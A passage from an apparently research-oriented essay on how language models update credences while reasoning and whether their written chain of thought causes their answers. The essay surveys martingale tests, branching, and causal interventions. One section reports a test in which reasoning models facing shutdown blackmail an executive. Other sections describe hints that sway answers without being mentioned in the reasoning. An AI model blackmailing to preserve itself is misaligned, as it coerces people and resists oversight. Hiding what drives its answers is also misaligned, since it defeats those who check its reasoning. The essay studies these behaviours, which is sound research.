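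The judge also saw every step at once, although the prompt told it to consider only the steps up to each point. If the ending influenced its earlier estimates, this alone could produce a positive score. For example, suppose one chain ends at 0.80 and another at 0.20, and the judge fills in the earlier estimates by moving from 0.50 toward each ending in changes of 0.10. Regressing the six changes on the credence before each change gives a slope of 0.6.

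He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against three other models, whose estimates correlated with its own at 0.75 to 0.78. For two human evaluators, who each rated about 20 problems, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. The researchers conclude that judge bias is highly unlikely to explain their results. The agreement shows that GPT-4o's estimates are not arbitrary, but the human evaluators did the same task and could have made the same errors. People who agree about how convincing a text is may all be wrong about what its writer believes. Showing the judge one prefix at a time would prevent it from looking ahead, and asking the model being studied for its credence would remove the need for a judge.

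The Martingale Score also misses some predictable changes. If every credence rose by 0.12, the slope would be zero and the rise would appear only in β₀, which is not part of the score. The score would also be zero if credences rose on strikes with a mediator and fell on strikes without one, as long as both groups started from the same mix of credences.

### Comparing a credence with its own branches

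Branching can detect these changes because it measures the expected change separately for each case. A researcher asks the model for its credence immediately after a prefix, has it finish reasoning from that prefix many times, and compares the immediate credence with the average of its final credences.

Suppose the model's immediate credence in the dock strike claim is 0.60, averaged over ten separate requests. Of 25 completed branches, 20 end at 0.80 and 5 at 0.40, so their average is 0.72, a difference of 0.12. If the ten immediate reports have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the difference is about 0.036, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.19. The researcher can therefore predict that the model's credence will rise on average, without knowing anything about the strike.

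The gap alone doesn't show whether the immediate credence or the one after reasoning is wrong. If 72% of similar claims are true, the immediate credence of 60% was too low. If 60% are true, the immediate credence was right and reasoning makes it less accurate.

The test works only because it includes the immediate credence. The branch average by itself always has the martingale property, however irrational the model is. Let Vₜ be the average final credence over all possible continuations after t sentences. By the law of total expectation,

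E[Vₜ₊₁ | prefix at t] = Vₜ

Grouping the continuations from sentence t by their next sentence cannot change their overall average, because they are the same continuations. For example, if half of a model's chains open by discussing the mediator and end at 0.7 on average, and the other half open by discussing the collapsed talks and end at 0.4 on average, the average before the opening sentence must be 0.55. A model that ends every chain at 0.99, whatever the evidence, has a branch average of 0.99 at every prefix, so its branch averages form a martingale even though its forecasts are terrible.

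*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* proves this result for the probability that the final answer will be correct. *BRIAR* (2026), a method for training models on trees of branching solutions, relies on the same result. Neither applies it to stated credences, but the proof also works for a final credence, because it requires only a number between 0 and 1 that is fixed by the end of the chain.

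*Conserved Verdicts* also proves that the gap between the forced reading and the branch average equals the total expected change still to come. So if the immediate report at the end of a chain matches the final credence, immediate reports at several points along each branch would show where the expected 12-point rise in credence occurs.

The paper measured the gap for correct answers instead of credences. At 379 points where the forced answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2. Accuracy could not have risen, because every forced answer at these points was already correct, so the loss does not show that reasoning generally makes answers worse. At the 12 points where the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct one, compared with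 98.0% at the other points. An average over all the points would hide this difference, which is a good reason to test each case separately.

Another experiment in the paper shows that a gap between the forced answer and the final answer can arise when something disturbs the forced answer. At 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the model claims to have made an error and gives a wrong answer as the correct one. An answer forced immediately afterward was correct in only 32.2% of cases. When the model continued reasoning, it ended with the correct answer in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The large gap shows how easily the forced answer changed, but it is weak evidence of where the reasoning was going.

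A gap in one case is also weak evidence of irrationality. In the multiplication example, an immediate credence of 0.1 followed by branches that all end at 1 may mean only that the model has not done the calculation yet. The researcher should collect gaps from many cases and test whether information the model could easily have used, such as its immediate credence, predicts them. Regressing the gaps on the immediate credences gives a Martingale Score based on the model's own reports. Random error in the immediate reports biases the slope downward, but the researcher can reduce this bias by using half of the reports as the predictor and the other half to calculate the gap. With a true slope of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.95, this gives an estimate of 0.095 instead of 0.045.

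If a simple rule predicts the gaps, that is better evidence of a flaw than a large gap in a single case. The model could apply a rule such as "move a little further from 0.5" without finishing its reasoning, whereas measuring the gap in a single case takes 25 copies of the model, which it cannot run first. The gaps may be small in some models, such as Eternis-Forecaster, whose answers rarely changed during reasoning.

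### Confirmation bias in the written reasoning

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. It could make credences move predictably if a model that leans toward an answer writes mainly supporting arguments and then treats them as a fair sample of the evidence. Suppose a model starts at 0.60 and lists three considerations in favor and one against, multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each one in favor and dividing them by 1.5 for the one against. Its credence rises to 0.77. A model that starts at 0.40 and lists one in favor and three against falls to 0.23. If the full evidence is evenly balanced, neither change is justified.

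Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for signs of this in Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They treated the probabilities a model gives the answer options without any reasoning as its prior belief, and counted the belief as strong when most of the probability was on one option. They then examined how the strength of this belief related to the model's chain of thought and the answer that followed.

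In the main analysis, which tested Mistral-7B on a set of commonsense questions, chains of thought tended to be shorter when the model's belief was strong. They also focused more on the answer they supported, contained fewer reasons for rejecting the others, and were more likely to support the model's original answer. When the belief was strong, the final answer depended less on qualities of the chain such as its relevance to the answer.

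These are correlations, and easy questions could produce some of them. A model is often confident about an easy question, needs only a short chain, and keeps its original answer because that answer is right. But Wan and colleagues show that strongly held wrong answers were especially likely to remain unchanged after the reasoning.

They also gave one model a chain written by another. They chose questions where the chain seemed sufficient to establish an answer but the model reading it had answered differently beforehand. The table shows how often that model adopted the answer the chain supported.

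| Questions | Writer | Reader | Strong prior belief | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| SocialIQA | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| SocialIQA | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

A rational reader would also show this trend, which Wan and colleagues see as evidence that a model's bias is hard to correct. Bayes' theorem gives the new odds as the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose there are two options and a chain favors option B by a factor of 10. A reader who gave A a probability of 0.60 should now give B about 0.87 and switch. A reader who gave A 0.95 should give B only about 0.34 and keep A. To show bias, researchers would have to find that readers keep their answers more often than the quality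 of their prior beliefs and the chains justifies.

The bias could also help explain why reasoning improves accuracy on some tasks more than others. A chain of thought helped all three models substantially on algebra problems, but it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%. Wan and colleagues argue that bias enters when a model has to recall facts. Supplying the relevant facts in one dataset made reasoning more helpful for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B but slightly less helpful for OLMo2-7B. The study covered only small models reasoning in a single pass, not models that revise their thinking over long chains.

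### Consistent updates and accurate beliefs

Probabilities can drift even when a model receives no new evidence and writes no reasoning. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same commonsense question repeatedly, one letter per line, and calculated the probability of each option before every answer. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. When the prompt already included five answers that the model had given separately, most of the early drift disappeared. They note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. This is another reason not to treat the first reading as the model's settled belief, because it may change simply as the model adjusts to an unusual task.

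When a question has one right answer, better problem solving can look like better consistency, because a model that solves the question both before and after more text is added will appear consistent, while a weaker model may change its answer by mistake. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which any option can be correct, then testing whether a model's belief remained consistent as the context grew. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text did, but it also increased logical failures.

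*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that stronger models' credences mostly followed the rules of probability within one conversation but frequently broke them when compared across separate conversations. Within a conversation, earlier credences are in the model's context, so it can make new ones fit. Branches are a stricter test because they do not share their answers. The paper also found that models that answered without reasoning did not update accurately on new evidence, even in a simple setting where a formula gives the correct credence.

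Following Bayes' theorem exactly does not guarantee good credences either. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways for a model to incorporate evidence and measured how far its updates deviated from Bayes' theorem. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates, but others that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb often performed better on the task. They conclude that the models' probabilistic assumptions about the world are wrong.

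Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 that the dock strike will end in time, and assumes that mediators are three times as common in strikes that end in time as in other strikes. If it then learns that the strike has a mediator, Bayes' theorem requires it to raise the probability to 0.75. But if mediators are really only 1.5 times as common in strikes that end in time, the correct probability is 0.60. A model that moves to 0.62 by rule of thumb is inconsistent with its own assumptions, but its forecast is better than 0.75. Training it to update consistently would make the forecast worse unless the training also corrected the assumption about mediators.

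## Does the written reasoning cause the change in belief?

Written reasoning affects a model's final answer, since the answer changes when researchers edit the text or move it to another prompt. However, many individual sentences have little effect, and a model can often answer a question from memory before it writes any reasoning. The text matters most when the model has to write down an intermediate result before it can take the next step. Nearly all of this evidence concerns final answers and decisions, not stated credences.

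### What clustering leaves open

In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiments, the prefix accounted for about half of the variance in credences on one case, but this doesn't show which part of the prefix was responsible. Suppose a prefix about a kidney patient starts with his diabetes, then has ten sentences on his age and blood pressure, and ends by calling the disease "quite likely". All five copies then report high credences. The opening may have determined everything after it, each of the ten sentences may have contributed a little, or the copies may have repeated the last line.

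The ICC also doesn't measure the model's starting credence, so the text may mostly reflect a leaning the model already had. An early leaning can affect the final credence directly or through what the model writes. To separate these routes, researchers have to change either the text or the prompt while keeping the other fixed.

### The effect of one sentence

Macar and colleagues estimate a sentence's effect by letting the model write something else in its place. Among the continuations they sample from the point just before sentence S, they select those whose first sentence, T, differs from S in meaning. Software represents each sentence as a list of numbers, and T counts as different if its similarity to S is below the median. The counterfactual importance of S is

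importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | a different T replaces S) ‖ p(answer | S stays)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose 90% of continuations answer yes when S stays and 60% when a different sentence replaces it. The importance of S is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the share fell only to 85%, the importance would be about 0.01. The measure doesn't show the direction of the effect, so for yes-or-no decisions the researchers also use the change in the share of yes answers.

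A model may also repeat a removed idea a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they have to resample before the idea stops reappearing, and call this number its resilience. They then recalculate the importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

The correction changed the results in a test scenario where a model managing a company's email learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Before the correction, all types of sentences seemed about equally important. Afterward, sentences that set out a plan stood out, while statements about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. The models also dropped those statements after one to four rounds of resampling.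 Removing such a statement barely changed how often the model chose blackmail, even though it reads like the motive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, since a motive could affect the model's internal processing without depending on any particular sentence.

A sentence in the chain of thought can predict the final answer without causing it. In one hiring experiment, 99% of the chains containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but the sentence had almost no effect of its own because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

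A model may need to write out its reasoning even when every sentence has low importance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the correct answer when resampled from any step. No single step changes the outcome, because the model can always write another that serves the same purpose. The paper recommends measuring the effects of steps using problems at the edge of a model's ability, where outcomes vary.

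### Why pasted text can understate the effect

Many earlier experiments tested the role of reasoning by pasting sentences into it. Macar and colleagues compared pasted sentences (off-policy) with ones the model produced at the same point (on-policy). In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or another reason to pause. The off-policy sentences came from the researchers, other models, or the same model's other chains. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers sampled a batch of next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning.

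Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the behavior. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the sentence were not there after about a quarter of the off-policy sentences, compared with 11% of the on-policy ones. In one case, after the inserted sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model went on discussing who had a keycard to the server room.

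A model can easily ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings. If inserting a sentence expressing doubt doesn't change the model's decision, doubts may have no influence on the decision, or the model may have ignored that sentence because it was out of place.

Some of the difference may also come from the on-policy sentences being more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative", referred to a plan that the model had just proposed, whereas a general expression of doubt might not refer to anything. The result was different on mathematics problems, where the model carried on unaffected after 32% of on-policy sentences but only 9% of handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

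### Steps with little effect on the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test every step of a chain by slightly changing the numbers in it. They force an answer after the step and record the probability of y*, the answer the model gives after its full chain. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step changed)

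sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps changed, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps changed, step changed)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

If changing a step lowers the probability of y* from 0.95 to 0.94 in the first case and has no effect in the second, the score is 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call steps at or below that level "decorative". On MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative steps included calculations and apparent self-checks, and were mixed in with steps that did affect the answer.

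Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super-120B's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. A smaller Nemotron model trained on chains shortened this way stayed at 88% accuracy on MATH while its chains fell from 732 tokens to 488. This is a reduction of one third, although the abstract gives it as 66%.

The score probably overstates how much of the reasoning is decorative. A changed number is off-policy text, so the model may correct for the error even if it would have used the original number. The method also relies on forced answers, which tend to miss the value of choosing a good plan. On an easy problem, the probability of y* may already be close to 1 early in the chain, leaving later steps little room to affect it.

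Whether the model uses a written step can also depend on its internal state. Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the activations at high- and low-scoring steps and added it to the activations while the model processed steps with changed numbers that it had been ignoring. On one set of competition problems, this steering made a 7-billion-parameter model switch from a right answer to a wrong one in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for an equally large random change to the activations. The words were the same in both cases, so their presence in the context window doesn't guarantee that they affect the answer.

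### Moving reasoning into a different prompt

Macar and colleagues also tested whether longer passages carry an influence that the text never mentions. They gave MMLU questions to a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and added a misleading hint to some of them, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)."

1. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made its answer more common by at least ten percentage points.
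2. For each question, they chose one chain that ended with the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.
3. They cut that chain after its first sentence, its second sentence and so on, and placed each partial chain after the same question without the hint.
4. They sampled 100 continuations from each point and counted how many gave the hinted answer.

The share generally rose as the model received more of the chain, usually gradually. The hint was no longer in the prompt, so only the transplanted text could have caused the rise. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning": a hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. With a hint in the prompt, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often.

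Part of the rise comes from how the chains were selected. Every chosen chain ended with the hinted answer, and a chain that ends with B tends to accumulate text favoring B even without a hint. Transplanting chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much the hint added. The experiment is stronger evidence that the text affects the answer than that the hint works gradually.

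Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, compare the part of a hint's effect that passes through the text with the part that bypasses it. They take one chain written with the hint and one written without it, and measure the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint in prompt, unhinted chain) − p(no hint, unhinted chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, hinted chain) − p(no hint, unhinted chain)

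For example, suppose the probability is 0.10 with no hint and the unhinted chain. If adding the hint to the prompt raises it to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If swapping in the hinted chain instead raises it to 0.50, the indirect effect is 0.40.

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers had selected chains that didn't seem to mention the hint. Its size relative to the direct effect varied. Hints hidden in the prompt's metadata mostly acted directly, while a subtler hint, marking the suggested option with black squares, mostly acted through the text. In Qwen3-32B, chains written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

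Some of these chains probably did mention the hint, because the automatic judge detected only 31% of such mentions. A chain may also contain its conclusion, which the model can then copy. The indirect effect therefore shows that the text matters, but it doesn't show that the argument in the text matters.

### Keeping the reasoning and changing the prompt

An informal experiment from 2026 reversed the transplant design by keeping the prefix and changing the prompt. It used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight reasoning model, on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median estimate without a bet, so if the bet had no effect, half the estimates would fall on each side.

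The researcher took 250 conversations, cut each chain of thought at five points, and continued it 25 times from each point under each of three prompts, for 93,750 continuations in total. One prompt had the original bet, another swapped the two causes, and the third had no bet. The researcher measured dependence on the prompt by calculating the share of estimates on the side that the original bet favored, then taking the difference in that share between the original and swapped prompts.

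This dependence fell from 0.62 before any reasoning to 0.26 after a fifth of the chain, because by then the written reasoning carried the bias. When the model continued the same prefixes with no bet in the prompt, its estimates still landed on the favored side 77% of the time, compared with an expected 50%. On the researcher's scale, the prefixes already contained 88% of the original bias, although most of them did not yet include an estimate. In a question about crochet, the model had only chosen some typical shawl sizes and stitch counts by that point. It then finished on the favored side in 22 of 25 runs with the original bet, 19 of 24 with no bet and 8 of 25 with the causes swapped.

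Overall, the figures imply that about 81% of continuations from the one-fifth point landed on the favored side with the original bet, 77% with no bet and 55% with the causes swapped. Removing the bet made almost no difference at this point, so the prefix had replaced the prompt as the source of the bias. Swapping the causes lowered the share by about 26 points, so a changed prompt could still influence the model.

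The bias entered the text earlier here than in most of the hinted MMLU chains. In an estimate, the first few assumptions can determine most of the result, whereas a multiple-choice argument can include a new fact at any point. The first cut was one fifth of the way through the chain, so the experiment can't show whether the change before that point was sudden or gradual.

The chains also contained text that only recorded a decision. In 147 of the 250 chains, the model stated which side it intended to take, but in 81% of those cases the statement came after the prompt had stopped affecting the answer.

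The experiment covers one artificial task, and 25 continuations are too few to detect a difference smaller than about 0.3 in a single conversation. A smaller test on Qwen3.6-35B, with 100 conversations, found a similar pattern. Dependence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 by the same point, when the text carried about 74% of the bias.

### Answers available before the reasoning

The transplanted text had an effect, but a model may also have an answer before it writes anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested for this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its probe predicts the final yes-or-no answer from activations recorded just before the reasoning. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, and guessing scores 0.5. The table averages the paper's results over the five models.

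| Task | Average AUC of the probe | Average change in accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Is a sentence about sports plausible? | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where models often had to work out the answer. The researchers report that the probe is generally less accurate on tasks where reasoning helps more. But reasoning improved accuracy almost as much on the sports questions as on logical deduction, and the probe predicted the sports answers well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning and also had the most predictable answers. A model may therefore lean strongly toward an answer before it reasons and still benefit from reasoning.

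The researchers then replaced the chain of thought with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. When they substituted a chain containing an error that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. The models usually didn't need the written reasoning to reach their answer, but a misleading chain could still change it.

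The researchers tested whether the early leaning affects the answer by steering the models along the direction the probe had found. This flipped correct answers more often than equally large changes in random directions did. The models then often invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. In an earlier run with Gemma 2 9B on the sports questions, 31 of 69 flipped answers had invented premises and 34 had conclusions that didn't follow.

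An invented premise suggests that the leaning influenced the text, while a conclusion that doesn't follow from the text suggests that the leaning affected the answer directly. But the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have pushed it toward "yes" or "no" at that point instead of changing an earlier belief. They acknowledge this and suggest ending the steering before the answer begins. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tested, even though a probe could partly predict its answers.

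### Answers computed during the reasoning

In multi-step arithmetic, models seem to work out the answer as they write. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained a separate probe for each token position and layer to read each variable's value from the activations.

Before the reasoning, the best probes for Qwen2.5-7B on problems of this form identified A 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time. During the reasoning, the best probes identified both at least 97% of the time. Eight other models showed the same pattern. For five of the nine models, the best score for A beforehand was exactly 17.8%, so the probes may have been guessing the most common digit. B needs only one addition, which may explain why probes could sometimes identify it before the reasoning.

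One test of causation used activation patching, which copies some of the model's activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. If the second run then gives the first problem's answer, the copied activations affected the output. Copying activations from the written reasoning often changed the answer, but copying them from the original problem statement rarely did. The answer depended mainly on the most recent equation needed to calculate it. To calculate A = 1 + 5, for example, the model used the line B = 5, which it had just written.

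Kudo and colleagues kept the original chain in place when they patched the activations for B = 2 + 3 in the problem statement, so the chain still contained B = 5. The statement could still have influenced the answer by determining what the model wrote, an effect they did not study. Their results show that once the reasoning is written, the model uses it instead of recalling an answer computed earlier. The prompts also included three solved examples, which taught the model to write out every step.

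### Which questions need the writing?

The two sets of results are consistent if what matters is whether the model can answer without writing. Kudo and colleagues make this argument, noting that many questions in the earlier probe experiments need only factual or commonsense knowledge, and that the probe struggled on logical deduction as it did in their arithmetic. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may recall Messi's sport in one pass but need to write down an intermediate result to finish a sum with several steps. Which questions require writing also depends on the model, since Boppana and colleagues found that larger models settled on an answer earlier for the same questions.

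*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives one model's partial chains to another model and also finds large differences between tasks. On AIME mathematics and ZebraLogic puzzles, forced answers remained poor until late in the chain. On MMLU-Pro, the receiving model did well even without any of the other model's reasoning, as long as it could reason for itself. The MMLU-Pro result shows that the receiving model didn't need the other model's text, but not that it could answer without writing any reasoning of its own.

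It is harder to tell whether the written reasoning causes the decision when a question has no single right answer. In their hiring experiment, Macar and colleagues changed only the candidate's name, which suggested either a Black woman or a White man. Differences in the kinds of sentences in the chain statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, averaged over eight résumés, though the result was significant for only five. This suggests that most of the bias passed through the text. But the estimate comes from a regression that would also count sentences that merely announced the decision as carrying the effect, so the true share could be lower.

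The written reasoning may cause only part of a forecast. If the briefing on the dock strike says that eight of the last ten strikes at the port ended soon after mediation began, a model could lean toward 0.8 before it writes any reasoning. Adjusting that figure for the collapsed talks and the time left before 1 March takes several steps, and each may depend on the one before. The written reasoning could then cause the adjustment but not the starting credence.
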